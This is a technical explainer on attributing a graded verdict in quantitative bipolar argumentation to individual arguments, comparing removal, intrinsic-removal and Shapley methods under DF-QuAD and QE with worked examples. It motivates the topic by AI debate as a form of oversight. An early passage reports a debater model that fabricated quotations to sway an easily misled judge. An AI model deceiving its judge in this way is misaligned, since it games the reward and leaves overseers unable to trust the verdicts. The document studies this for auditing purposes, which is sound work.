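# Attributing a Graded Verdict to Individual Arguments in Quantitative Argumentation

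## How an argument graph produces a graded verdict

Quantitative argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence that treats a dispute as a network of claims and computes a score for each one. Every claim starts with a score between 0 and 1. Attacking claims lower it, supporting claims raise it, and a fixed rule determines the result. The main claim's final score is a graded verdict on the dispute, such as 0.9 for a claim that held up well or 0.1 for one that did not. People who receive a verdict often want to know which argument produced it. Suppose a claim started at 0.5 and finished at 0.125 after twenty arguments. They can't tell from the final score whether one objection caused nearly all of the drop or a dozen weak ones caused it together.

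The same question arises in AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the primary approaches to the supervision problem. But judges make mistakes. In the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but mostly failed to help weaker language models, whose accuracy fell in some settings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate as a source of training rewards, describes a debater that routinely fabricated quotations instead of criticising the mathematics, and a judge that was easy to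 sway. An auditor who sees only the verdict of such a debate cannot tell whether it rested on a sound objection or an invented quotation. If the auditor also knew how much each subclaim moved the verdict, they would at least know where to look first.

### Arguments, attacks and supports

In a simple example, the main claim, a, is "the bridge is safe to reopen". Argument b, "the inspection found a crack", attacks a, and argument c, "the ultrasound log records the crack", supports b. All three start with a score of 0.5.

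Formally, an argument graph has four parts: a finite set of arguments, a function τ that gives each argument its base score, a set of attacks and a set of supports. Each attack or support is an arrow from one argument to another, and no arrow can be both. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, call this structure a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Other papers use "graph" instead of "framework" and write QBAG. "Bipolar" refers to the two kinds of arrow. Older formalisms are special cases of this structure. For example, without supports and with every base score at its maximum, the graph becomes the kind of framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, whose classical evaluation only accepts or rejects arguments.

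The base score τ(x) is the number an argument x has before its attackers and supporters affect it. It may stand for credibility or importance, and it has to come from outside the graph. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, suggests using the track record of the person who makes the argument. An expert with five correct assessments and two wrong ones would get 5/7, or about 0.71. Adding imaginary successes and failures avoids relying too heavily on a short record. One of each lowers the score to about 0.67, and ten of each lower it to about 0.56. Even this simple method leaves considerable room for choice, and every later number depends on the choice made.

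The final strength σ(x) is the number assigned to argument x after accounting for its attackers and supporters. The topic argument, here a, is the one whose final strength we want to explain. The wording of the claims does not affect the calculation, so a dispute about a planning application with the same arrows and base scores would produce the same final strengths.

### Aggregation and influence

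A gradual semantics is a rule that turns base scores, attacks and supports into final strengths. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) identified a design that many known rules share. A modular semantics handles each argument in two steps. The first, aggregation, combines the strengths of the argument's direct attackers and supporters into one number, which is positive if the supporters outweigh the attackers and negative in the opposite case. The second, influence, moves the base score up or down according to that number. An aggregate of zero leaves the base score unchanged, so an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score as its final strength.

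The aggregation step uses the final strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, so these must be calculated first. This is always possible if the arrows never lead from an argument back to itself. We can start with the arguments that have no incoming arrows, then score each other argument once everything pointing at it has a score. Potyka (2018) proves in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that a single forward pass of this kind gives every final strength, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

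This does not work for graphs with cycles. If a and b attack each other, neither can be scored first. The usual remedy is to update all the scores repeatedly until they settle, but for some graphs and some semantics they never do. All the graphs discussed here are therefore free of cycles. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) adopt the same restriction in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*. They point out that many applications have a hierarchical or temporal order that prevents cycles. One example is a debate in which each new argument answers an earlier one.

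### Two ways to score: DF-QuAD and QE

DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, came out of work on engineering design, where teams weigh arguments for and against competing options. An earlier algorithm, QuAD, had an awkward habit. An option with very strong attackers and no supporter could score 0, and then a single very weak supporter could make its score leap. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed DF-QuAD to remove the jump. Its aggregate for an argument x is

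α(x) = ∏ (1 − σ(y)) over all attackers y of x, minus ∏ (1 − σ(z)) over all supporters z of x,

where a product over no arguments counts as 1. The influence step is then

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · α(x), if α(x) ≥ 0

σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) · |α(x)|, if α(x) < 0.

Each product is the share of possible attack or support that the arguments leave unused. An attacker of strength 0.5 leaves half unused, and a second attacker of strength 0.5 takes up half of what remains, so their combined force is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Supporters combine in the same way, and α(x) is the supporters' combined force minus the attackers'. In the influence step, an α(x) of 0.4 moves the score 40 per cent of the way from the base score to 1, and an α(x) of −0.4 moves it 40 per cent of the way to 0. In an example that Rago and colleagues take from a real decision about ventilation controls, three objections attack the argument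 that elderly occupants need simpler settings. With all base scores at 0.5, the objections have a combined force of 0.875, and DF-QuAD lowers the argument's score from 0.5 to 0.0625.

Multiplication has a side effect at the top of the scale. An attacker of strength 1 makes the attackers' product zero, and after that no other attacker can change it. Potyka counts this saturation as a weakness of the QuAD family, and it is one reason for the quadratic energy semantics, QE, which adds strengths instead. QE first computes the energy at x,

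E(x) = Σ σ(z) over all supporters z of x, minus Σ σ(y) over all attackers y of x,

and passes it through the curve

h(v) = v² / (1 + v²).

The final strength is

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · h(E(x)), if E(x) ≥ 0

σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) · h(|E(x)|), if E(x) < 0.

Potyka derives this from a physical picture in which supporters push the strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and a force like gravity pulls it back to the base score. In the corresponding differential equation, the strength s of an argument x changes at the rate τ(x) − s + (1 − τ(x)) · h(E(x)) when the supporters outweigh the attackers, and at the rate τ(x) − s − τ(x) · h(|E(x)|) when the attackers outweigh the supporters. Setting the rate to zero and solving for s gives the two lines above. The curve h is nearly flat close to zero, since h(0.1) is only about 0.01. It reaches 0.5 at an energy of 1 and 0.8 at an energy of 2,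 but never reaches 1. Under QE, small imbalances therefore barely change an argument's strength, and no finite number of attackers can reduce a positive base score to a strength of 0.

*Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) presents a third rule, the Euler-based semantics, which also adds strengths. Under this rule, an argument with a base score of 0 or 1 always keeps that score as its strength, and attacks and supports do not have symmetrical effects.

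### The bridge example, step by step

The bridge dispute illustrates an abstract three-argument example from Kampik and colleagues, with the same structure and base scores. The forward pass runs from c to b to a.

Under DF-QuAD, nothing points at c, so σ(c) = 0.5. Argument b has no attackers and one supporter. Its aggregate is 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which moves it half of the way from 0.5 to 1:

σ(b) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

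Argument a has one attacker and no supporters. Its aggregate is (1 − 0.75) − 1 = −0.75, which moves it three quarters of the way from 0.5 to 0:

σ(a) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.

QE also leaves c at 0.5. The energy at b is 0.5, and h(0.5) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so

σ(b) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The energy at a is −0.6, and h(0.6) = 0.36/1.36 ≈ 0.265, so

σ(a) ≈ 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.265 ≈ 0.368.

Both rules produce a verdict against reopening the bridge, but DF-QuAD's is much stronger. The difference comes entirely from the influence step. No argument has more than one arrow pointing at it, and for a single attacker or supporter, both aggregation formulas return that argument's strength, with a minus sign for an attack. DF-QuAD then applies this number in full, while the curve in QE shrinks 0.5 to 0.2.

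The aggregation formulas give different results once several arguments bear on the same target. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, two attackers of strength 1 and one supporter of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD, both products are zero, so the aggregate is zero and the claim stays at 0.5; the second attacker has no effect. Under QE, the energy is −1 and the claim drops to 0.25. The graph does not determine which verdict is better, so a final strength and any account of which argument produced it both depend on the chosen semantics.

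### Why final strengths do not show who mattered

Even in very small graphs, the argument with the highest computed score may not be the one that decided the verdict.

If we add a fourth argument to the dispute, d, "the contractor repainted the railings last spring", with a base score of 0.95 and no arrows to or from anything, its final strength is 0.95, the highest in the graph. But d has no effect on the verdict. All the semantics that Kampik and colleagues compare satisfy a principle called directionality, under which one argument can affect another only along a path of arrows. No path leads from d to the claim about the bridge's safety. An AI debater that fills a transcript with true but irrelevant statements would produce many arguments like d.

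Argument c, the ultrasound log, poses a different difficulty because it affects a only through b, the crack report. Although c is a supporter, it works against the main claim because it supports an objection. Under DF-QuAD, c raises b's final strength from 0.5 to 0.75. Crediting b with the whole fall in a's strength would ignore this contribution, but the three final strengths do not determine how much of the fall is due to b and how much to c.

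Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022), in *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, work through a graph of six arguments in which QE raises the topic's score from 0.5 to 0.519. One argument, f, has the highest possible final strength, 1, but helps the topic only indirectly, by attacking one of the topic's attackers. Another, b, supports the topic directly but has the lowest final strength in the graph, 0.172. Measured by how sensitive the topic's score is to each argument's base score, b matters more than f (0.158 against 0.101). Čyras and colleagues add that f's role is clear only because the graph is simple. If f also attacked one of the topic's supporters, it would help the topic along one path and hurt it along another, and a reader could not tell from the arrows alone which effect was larger.

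### Attribution

An attribution is a number for how much one argument contributed to the topic argument's final strength. It is positive if the argument raised that strength and negative if it lowered it. In the bridge example, a's final strength minus its base score is −0.375 under DF-QuAD and about −0.132 under QE, and b and c are the two arguments that could explain this change. One method deletes an argument and rescores the graph, another divides the change among the arguments using Shapley values from game theory, and a third measures how the verdict responds to a slight change in an argument's base score. These methods can give different numbers for the same argument in the same graph because they measure different things.

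An attribution explains a computed score, whichever method produces it. If the crack report accounts for most of the verdict on the bridge, that is a reason to check the report, but it is not evidence that the crack exists.

The idea began with graphs that contain only attacks. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic (2017), in *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value*, asked how to divide the strength an argument loses among the attacks directly upon it. They wanted to support practical tasks such as spotting attacks that have no effect and helping a debater choose which opposing argument to answer. Their measure covers only direct attacks, so in a longer chain it would give more distant arguments no share of the topic's loss. Delobelle and Villata (2019), in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, measured the impact of any argument, near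 or distant, by comparing the topic's score with and without it, though still without supports. In 2022, Čyras and colleagues extended the idea to graphs with both attacks and supports, proposing several candidate measures in a workshop paper they described as a very preliminary step. In 2024, Kampik and colleagues compared those candidates systematically, testing four measures under five semantics against a list of principles, and found that no measure satisfies every principle. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2025), continuing the work on attack-only graphs in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, corrected the 2019 measure, which gave an impact of zero to an argument that attacks itself even though nothing else could have lowered its score.

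## Deleting an argument and rescoring

The simplest attribution method compares the actual verdict with the one the same dispute would have produced without a given argument. We delete the argument along with every arrow that starts or ends at it, leave all other base scores alone, and run the forward pass again. The removal attribution of an argument x to the topic argument a is

σ(a) in the full graph, minus σ(a) in the graph without x.

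Removal can't measure how much the topic argument contributes to its own strength, because deleting the topic leaves nothing to score. The method is still in regular use. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to explain why one claim ends up stronger than another.

In the bridge example, DF-QuAD lowers the safety claim a from 0.5 to 0.125. If we delete the crack report b, nothing attacks a any more. The ultrasound log c is still in the graph, but no path leads from it to a, so a stays at 0.5:

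removal attribution of b = 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

If we delete c instead, b keeps its base score of 0.5, and a drops only half of the way to 0, to 0.25:

removal attribution of c = 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125.

These two numbers add up to −0.5, although the verdict moved by only −0.375. The excess comes from counting c's effect twice. On its own, b would have lowered a's score by 0.25, and c's support for b lowered it by a further 0.125. Deleting b undoes both reductions, and deleting c undoes the 0.125 again. QE has a smaller overlap, with about −0.132 for b and −0.032 for c against a total fall of 0.132. As percentages of the total fall, the DF-QuAD figures are 100 per cent for the crack report and 33 per cent for the log.

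### Leaving out borrowed strength

One response is to stop crediting b with the help it got from c. The idea comes from Delobelle and Villata's 2019 measure for attack-only graphs. In those graphs the distortion is in the opposite direction, because an argument's attackers make it look less important than it would on its own.

One of their examples shows this under the h-categoriser, an attack-only semantics in which an argument's strength is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' strengths. The topic has two objections against it. A reply attacks one of the objections, and two further arguments attack the reply, cutting its strength from 1 to 0.333. The topic's strength is 0.444. Without the reply it would be 0.4, so the removal attribution of the reply is 0.044. But deleting the reply also disconnects its two attackers from the topic, so 0.044 is the joint effect of all three arguments.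 Deleting all three gives the same number.

Delobelle and Villata therefore score the topic once with the reply's attackers deleted and once with the reply itself deleted, and take the difference as the reply's contribution. Without its attackers, the reply has full strength and the topic scores 0.5. Without the reply, the topic scores 0.4, so the reply contributes 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Its two attackers together contribute −0.056, and the sum is again 0.044.

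Čyras and colleagues carried the idea over to graphs with supports. Their version, the intrinsic removal attribution, starts by cutting every arrow that points at x, whether attack or support. It is the topic's final strength in that trimmed graph minus its final strength with x deleted. For the crack report, cutting the arrow from the log leaves b at 0.5 and a at 0.25, so

intrinsic removal attribution of b = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

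No argument points at the log, so its attribution stays at −0.125, and the two attributions now add up to the actual change of −0.375. Intrinsic attributions always add up to the actual change when the arguments form a single chain, because each one then measures the effect of making the chain one argument longer. They may not when several arguments point at the same target.

The correction can be large. Kampik and colleagues apply both versions to a graph that explains a film's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. In this graph, the quality of the acting supports the film, and the performances of two actors support the acting. Acting has a removal attribution of about 0.051 and an intrinsic one of about 0.032, so more than a third of its apparent effect came from the two performances.

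Not everyone accepts that the correction is an improvement. Čyras and colleagues point out that an argument "absorbs" the contributions of its own attackers and supporters, and that its presence allows them to reach the topic. If nobody had reported a crack, the log entry would have had no bearing on the bridge's safety in this graph. The intrinsic variant can also miss an argument that matters. Suppose the crack report had a base score of 0, perhaps because its author is unknown, while the log kept its 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the log would raise the report to 0.5, and the report would lower a from 0.5 to 0.25. Deleting the report would return a to 0.5, yet the report's intrinsic attribution is 0 because it has no strength without the log. Kampik and colleagues use a similar graph to show that the intrinsic variant can fail counterfactuality, the principle that an attribution's sign should match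 the effect of deletion. Plain removal is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know what would happen if a claim were struck from the record, while the intrinsic variant suits someone who wants to know how much the claim contributed before anyone supported or attacked it.

### Cutting arrows instead of deleting attackers

Delobelle and Villata restored an argument to full strength by deleting its attackers. Al Anaissy and colleagues found that this causes a problem when one of those attackers also reaches the topic by another path. Deleting that attacker also removes its separate effect on the topic, so the comparison no longer isolates the argument under study.

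A variation on the bridge dispute shows the problem. Suppose we leave out the log and add the argument "the inspector was not qualified", which attacks both the crack report and a, the claim that the bridge is safe. All base scores are 0.5, and the semantics is DF-QuAD. To measure the crack report by the 2019 method, we first delete the argument about the inspector. The crack report is then the only attacker of a, and a scores 0.25. Next we restore the argument about the inspector and delete the crack report. Again a has only one attacker and scores 0.25. The difference is 0, so the method finds that the crack report has no effect on a, even though it attacks a.

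Cutting only the arrow from the attacker to the argument under study fixes the problem. Both objections then attack a at strength 0.5, so their combined force is 0.75 and a scores 0.125. Subtracting the 0.25 that a scores without the crack report gives −0.125.

In the example from Al Anaissy and colleagues, two arguments attack each other and both attack a third, which attacks the topic. The graph contains cycles, but the h-categoriser can still score it. Each of the two arguments helps the topic by weakening the third. The original measure compares a graph that contains only one of the pair with a graph that contains only the other, and since the two play identical roles, the impact is 0. With the repair, the topic scores 0.397 when the other's attack on the argument is removed and 0.382 when the argument itself is absent, so its impact is 0.015. The repair leaves the other four impacts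 in their table unchanged, and they say that the original definition works well in general. The intrinsic variant for graphs with supports never had this problem, because Čyras and colleagues defined it by cutting arrows from the start.

### When either of two arguments would have been enough

A more serious failure affects both plain and intrinsic removal. Suppose two objections attack the claim that the bridge is safe: "a main cable has snapped" and "a pier has collapsed". Both have strength 1, and the claim has a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the aggregate is (1 − 1) × (1 − 1) − 1 = −1, and the claim falls to 0. If we delete either objection, the aggregate is (1 − 1) − 1 = −1, so the claim stays at 0. Both objections therefore get a removal attribution of 0, although together they lowered the claim from 0.5 to 0. The intrinsic variant also gives 0, because no argument attacks or supports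 either objection.

Čyras and colleagues had already encountered the problem in 2022, under a rule that counts only an argument's strongest attacker. According to Kampik and colleagues, it arises under any semantics in which a single attacker of strength 1 already has the maximum effect.

The failure is milder under QE. The energy at the claim is −2 and h(2) = 0.8, so the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Deleting one objection changes the energy to −1 and the claim's score to 0.25. Each objection therefore gets 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, and together they account for −0.3 of the total change of −0.4.

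The problem with DF-QuAD persists when strengths are just below 1. With two objections of strength 0.9, the claim ends at 0.005, and deleting either one would raise it to 0.05. Each objection therefore gets −0.045, and the two scores together account for less than a fifth of the claim's fall.

The zeros can also mislead an auditor about which arguments mattered. Suppose the two objections of strength 1 under DF-QuAD are joined by a supporter, "the road surface is new", with strength 0.2. The attackers' product is 0 and the supporters' product is 0.8, so the aggregate is −0.8 and the claim scores 0.1. Deleting either objection still changes nothing, but deleting the supporter lowers the claim to 0. The supporter is therefore the only argument with a non-zero removal attribution, even though the two objections settled the dispute.

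Removal attribution measures whether an argument was necessary for the score, given everything else in the graph. An argument that would have been sufficient by itself can still get 0 if another argument would produce the same score without it. The effect grows with the number of such arguments. Kampik and colleagues use QE to score a topic with a base score of 0.5 and up to twenty supporters, all of strength 1. The figures below follow from the QE formula.

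| Supporters | Topic's final strength | Total rise | Removal attribution of each supporter | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.481 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With ten supporters, the topic's score has risen almost as far as it can. Dividing that rise equally would credit each supporter with about 0.05, but deleting any one of them lowers the score by only about 0.001. Kampik and colleagues say such small numbers can be considered misleading.

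How far the sum of the individual impacts is from the total change depends on the semantics. Delobelle and Villata use the term "balanced impact" for the property that two arguments' separate impacts add up to their joint impact. The h-categoriser lacks this property, since one unattacked objection lowers a claim's score by 0.5 but two together lower it by 0.667, not 1. The counting semantics, which adds up lines of attack and defence of different lengths, has it. One objection lowers the score by 0.49, and two lower it by 0.98. Under a semantics with balanced impact, the individual impacts in an acyclic attack-only graph add up to the topic's whole change. DF-QuAD and QE lack the property, as the cable and pier examples show.

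Deleting both objections at once would reveal the missing effect. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends removal to sets of arguments in this way, but someone using it has to know which arguments to delete together.

Redundant arguments are common in discussions between AI systems because the systems tend to repeat a point in different words. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion and rescoring to explain the outcome of discussions among several language models. Its system arranges the arguments for and against each candidate answer in a tree with the answer at its root, and another model assigns the base scores. The system then cuts the one arrow that leads from an argument towards the root and rescores the answer. This gives the same score as deleting the argument, because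 the argument has no other route to the root. The system uses these scores to identify the most influential argument and the most decisive chain of arguments.

Jin and colleagues warn that near-duplicates saturate the strengths and make such explanations less informative. Their system therefore discards a new argument if its wording is too similar to that of an argument already in the graph. The filter should help when a debater has made the same objection five times. But the cable and the pier are different objections in different words, so both would pass the filter and could still get 0.

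### When a distant argument gets more than a near one

Kampik and colleagues found that removal attribution can violate a principle they call proximity. Under this principle, which seems natural, an argument that acts on the topic only through another argument should matter less than the one it acts through. The violation occurs in a graph of three arguments, where one argument attacks the topic and another attacks that attacker. Under QE, the size of the attribution is about 0.0012 for the nearer argument and about 0.0037 for the farther one.

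The reason is easier to see with larger numbers. The crack report again attacks the safety claim, and both have a base score of 0.5. A new argument, "the photographs show a different bridge", has a base score of 0.9 and attacks the crack report. Under DF-QuAD, the crack report falls to 0.05 and the safety claim only to 0.475. Deleting the crack report raises the claim to 0.5, so the report gets −0.025. Deleting the argument about the photographs restores the crack report to 0.5 and lowers the claim to 0.25, so that argument gets +0.225, nine times as large in magnitude. Deleting the crack report changes little because the argument about the photographs has already reduced the report's score to almost zero.

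This result is surprising but hardly a defect. If a rebuttal refuted an objection, an auditor should check the rebuttal first, and removal attribution points to it. The sum of the two attributions is less helpful. It is +0.2, although the claim's strength fell by 0.025, so even the sign is wrong.

The intrinsic variant restores the expected order here. It gives the crack report −0.25, the effect the report would have had if nobody had answered it, and leaves the argument about the photographs at +0.225. But Kampik and colleagues found graphs in which the intrinsic variant also violates proximity. They found no attribution method that satisfies proximity under any of the semantics they examined, although they left one combination of method and semantics open. They dropped proximity from their main list of principles.

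### What it costs to compute

Removal attribution rescores the topic once for each argument, so explaining a verdict on twenty arguments takes twenty quick passes beyond the original forward pass. The intrinsic variant needs up to twice as many, because it scores the topic once with the arrows cut and once with the argument removed.

Searching for redundant arguments takes more computation. Twenty arguments form 190 pairs, and there are more than a million ways to choose which ones to delete. Each run only recomputes a formula with the remaining base scores held fixed, which takes far less work than deleting claims from a transcript and asking a real judge to decide again.

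## Sharing the change among all arguments with Shapley values

Under DF-QuAD, removal attribution gives the snapped cable and the collapsed pier 0 each because it deletes arguments only from the complete dispute. Shapley attribution also measures an argument's effect in smaller versions of the dispute, where some of the other arguments are missing, and averages the effect over all versions. The method comes from a rule for dividing money among people who earned it together, and its shares always add up to the total change in the topic's score.

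### The rule in game theory

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a value function v. For every group of players, or coalition, v gives what the group could earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing. Suppose a singer alone would earn 100 euros for an evening, a pianist alone 50, and the two together 210. A player's marginal contribution is how much their arrival raises a coalition's earnings. For the singer, this is 100 if she arrives first and 210 − 50 = 160 if the pianist is already there. The Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive. With two possible orders, the singer gets (100 + 160)/2 = 130 and the pianist gets (50 + 110)/2 = 80.

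With n players there are n! orders, but a player's marginal contribution depends only on who has already arrived, whatever the sequence. If S is the set of earlier arrivals, its members can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the players who come after player i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. *MeClear* (2026), a paper on clearing the memory of AI agents, uses this count to turn the average over orders into the usual formula:

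φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 and proved that no other rule satisfies the following four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
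- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Dividing everything equally, regardless of what anyone contributed, satisfies all of these except the null-player axiom.

The uniqueness proof writes any game as a sum of simple games, one for each coalition T. In the simple game for T, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it includes every member of T, and otherwise earns nothing. Players outside T are null players, so they get 0. Symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among the members of T. Additivity then fixes each player's share in the original game as the sum of their shares in the simple games. The musicians' earnings for the evening split into 100 for the singer, 50 for the pianist and a bonus of 60 for playing together. Dividing the bonus equally gives the singer 130 and the pianist 80, as before. *Mathematically rigorous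 proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the corresponding uniqueness theorem for explanations of machine-learning models.

### Arguments as players

Kampik and colleagues treat every argument except the topic as a player. A coalition S "earns" the change that its arguments make to the topic's strength. Let σ_S(a) be the strength of the topic a in the graph that contains only a, the arguments in S and the arrows among them. The value of S is then σ_S(a) − τ(a). The base score cancels when we subtract one coalition's value from another's, so the Shapley attribution of an argument x is

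φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ σ_{S ∪ {x}}(a) − σ_S(a) ],

summed over all sets S that contain neither x nor a, where n is the number of arguments other than the topic. Kampik and colleagues write the formula in terms of deleting arguments from the full graph. The result is the same, because every order of deletion is an order of addition read backwards.

The bridge example has two players, the crack report b and the ultrasound log c, so there are two orders in which they can be added. Under DF-QuAD, the safety claim has a strength of 0.5 on its own, 0.25 with b, 0.5 with c and 0.125 with both.

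| Order of arrival | Change when b arrives | Change when c arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then c | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| c, then b | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Average | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |

The breakdown into simple games explains these numbers. The report alone lowers the claim's strength by 0.25, the log alone has no effect, and together they lower it by a further 0.125, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. Plain removal attributed the full 0.125 to each argument, and intrinsic removal attributed it only to the log. Under QE, the same calculation gives about −0.116 for the report and −0.016 for the log.

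The totals in the table are equal because, whatever order we add the arguments in, the changes sum to σ(a) − τ(a). The first change starts from τ(a), each later change starts where the previous one ended, and the last one ends at σ(a), so the intermediate strengths cancel. Averaging over orders preserves this sum, which proves efficiency. The proof requires only that a topic without attackers or supporters keeps its base score, which holds under all five semantics that Kampik and colleagues examined. Of the four attribution methods they compared, only Shapley attribution satisfies efficiency.

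The null-player axiom gives 0 to any argument with no path to the topic, such as the one about the repainted railings. If an auditor scores the bridge dispute under both DF-QuAD and QE and reports the average verdict, additivity implies that each argument's attribution is the average of its two attributions. For the crack report, this is the average of −0.3125 and −0.116, or about −0.214.

### What averaging repairs

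With the cable and the pier, whichever objection is added first lowers the claim from 0.5 to 0, and the second changes nothing. Each objection comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −0.25. Shapley attribution also corrects the case where the new road surface, a supporter of strength 0.2, was the only argument with a non-zero removal attribution. The road surface raises the claim by 0.1 in every order, from 0.5 to 0.6 if it comes first and from 0 to 0.1 if it comes later, so it gets +0.1. The two objections get −0.25 each, and the three attributions sum to the actual change of −0.4.

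Redundancy is harder to spot when many moderately useful arguments say much the same thing. In the QE example from Kampik and colleagues, with n supporters of strength 1 and a topic with a base score of 0.5, the topic's total rise is

0.5 · h(n) = 0.5 · n² / (1 + n²).

All the supporters play the same role, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets one nth of the rise:

Shapley attribution = 0.5 · n / (1 + n²).

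Deleting one supporter reduces the energy to n − 1, which gives

removal attribution = 0.5 · [h(n) − h(n − 1)] = 0.5 · (2n − 1) / [(1 + n²)(1 + (n − 1)²)].

For n = 10 supporters, the Shapley attribution is 5/101, or about 0.0495, which is 43 times the removal attribution of 9.5/8282, or about 0.0011. The ratio rises to about 186 for n = 20 because the Shapley attribution shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the removal attribution in proportion to 1/n³.

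The Shapley figure is larger because it averages the changes from all ten supporters, while removal attribution uses only the last change. The first supporter added raises the topic's strength by 0.25, the second by 0.15, the third by 0.05 and the tenth by only 0.0011. The Shapley figure is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to know where the rise came from.

### Multiplying shares along chains of attacks

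Al Anaissy and colleagues use Shapley values differently, in a measure for attack-only graphs. They start from the 2017 method for dividing an argument's loss of strength among its direct attacks. The players are the attacks on one argument, and each attack's share is its average effect over all the orders in which those attacks could be added. The shares add up to the argument's total loss of strength.

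The impact of a distant argument is the sum of the contributions from every path of attacks between it and the topic. Each path contributes the product of the shares along it. This counts as negative if the path has an odd number of attacks, since the argument is then attacking the topic or one of its defenders, and positive if the number is even.

The two approaches give different results on a chain in which the argument about the photographs attacks the crack report and the report attacks the safety claim. Under the h-categoriser, the photographs have strength 1, the report 0.5 and the claim 0.667. The attack on the report lowers its strength by 0.5, and the attack on the claim lowers its strength by 0.333. The path-based impact of the report is −0.333, and that of the photographs is 0.5 × 0.333 ≈ +0.167. If the arguments are the players instead, the report lowers the claim by 0.5 when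 it is added first and by 0.333 when it is added second, which averages to −0.417. The photographs have no effect on the claim when added first and raise it by 0.167 when added second, which averages to +0.083.

The arguments-as-players figures add up to the claim's actual change of −0.333. The path-based figures add up to only −0.167, because the direct attack already accounts for the whole loss and the credit for the photographs is then added to it. Al Anaissy and colleagues offer a rescaled version that adds up to the loss, with attackers counted as positive. In this chain it gives 0.667 to the report and −0.333 to the photographs, so it attributes to the report twice the loss that occurred. The path-based measure also keeps every argument at the strength it has in the full dispute, so it doesn't account for how strong the crack report would be without the photographs.

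Its main attraction is that the impact of several arguments together is the sum of their separate impacts, so the measure can total what one participant contributed. In an example with three city councillors debating whether diesel cars should stay in the city centre, the councillor who wants a ban has an impact of −0.32 under the h-categoriser. The deletion-based measure gives −0.5, because it scores the demand for a ban as though nobody had answered it. The path-based measure also works on graphs with cycles, where it adds up infinitely many paths whose contributions shrink with each trip around the loop. For an argument that attacks only itself, Al Anaissy and colleagues obtain about −0.276.

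They argue that their method takes less computation than treating arguments as players, and in a sparse graph the difference is large. If each of twenty arguments has at most three attackers, the method needs at most eight small calculations per argument, or 160 in all. Treating the arguments as players can require more than a million rescorings.

### When the sign contradicts deletion

An argument can have a positive Shapley attribution even though it lowers the topic's strength. In a DF-QuAD graph constructed by Kampik and colleagues, one argument has a Shapley attribution of about +0.0021, but deleting it raises the topic's strength by about 0.0109. They found such conflicts under all five semantics, so Shapley attribution fails counterfactuality under each.

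The conflict in their example is small, but it can be much larger. The argument "the inspector was not qualified" attacks both the crack report and the safety claim. If the crack report has a base score of 0.9 and the other two arguments have 0.5, the claim ends at 0.1375 under DF-QuAD. Without the argument about the inspector, the crack report would keep its full strength and the claim would end at 0.05, so the argument raises the claim by 0.0875. But if the argument is added before the crack report, it has no report to weaken, and it lowers the claim from 0.5 to 0.25. Its Shapley attribution is the average of −0.25 and +0.0875, or about −0.081. An auditor who removed the argument because of this negative score would lower the safety claim from 0.1375 to 0.05.

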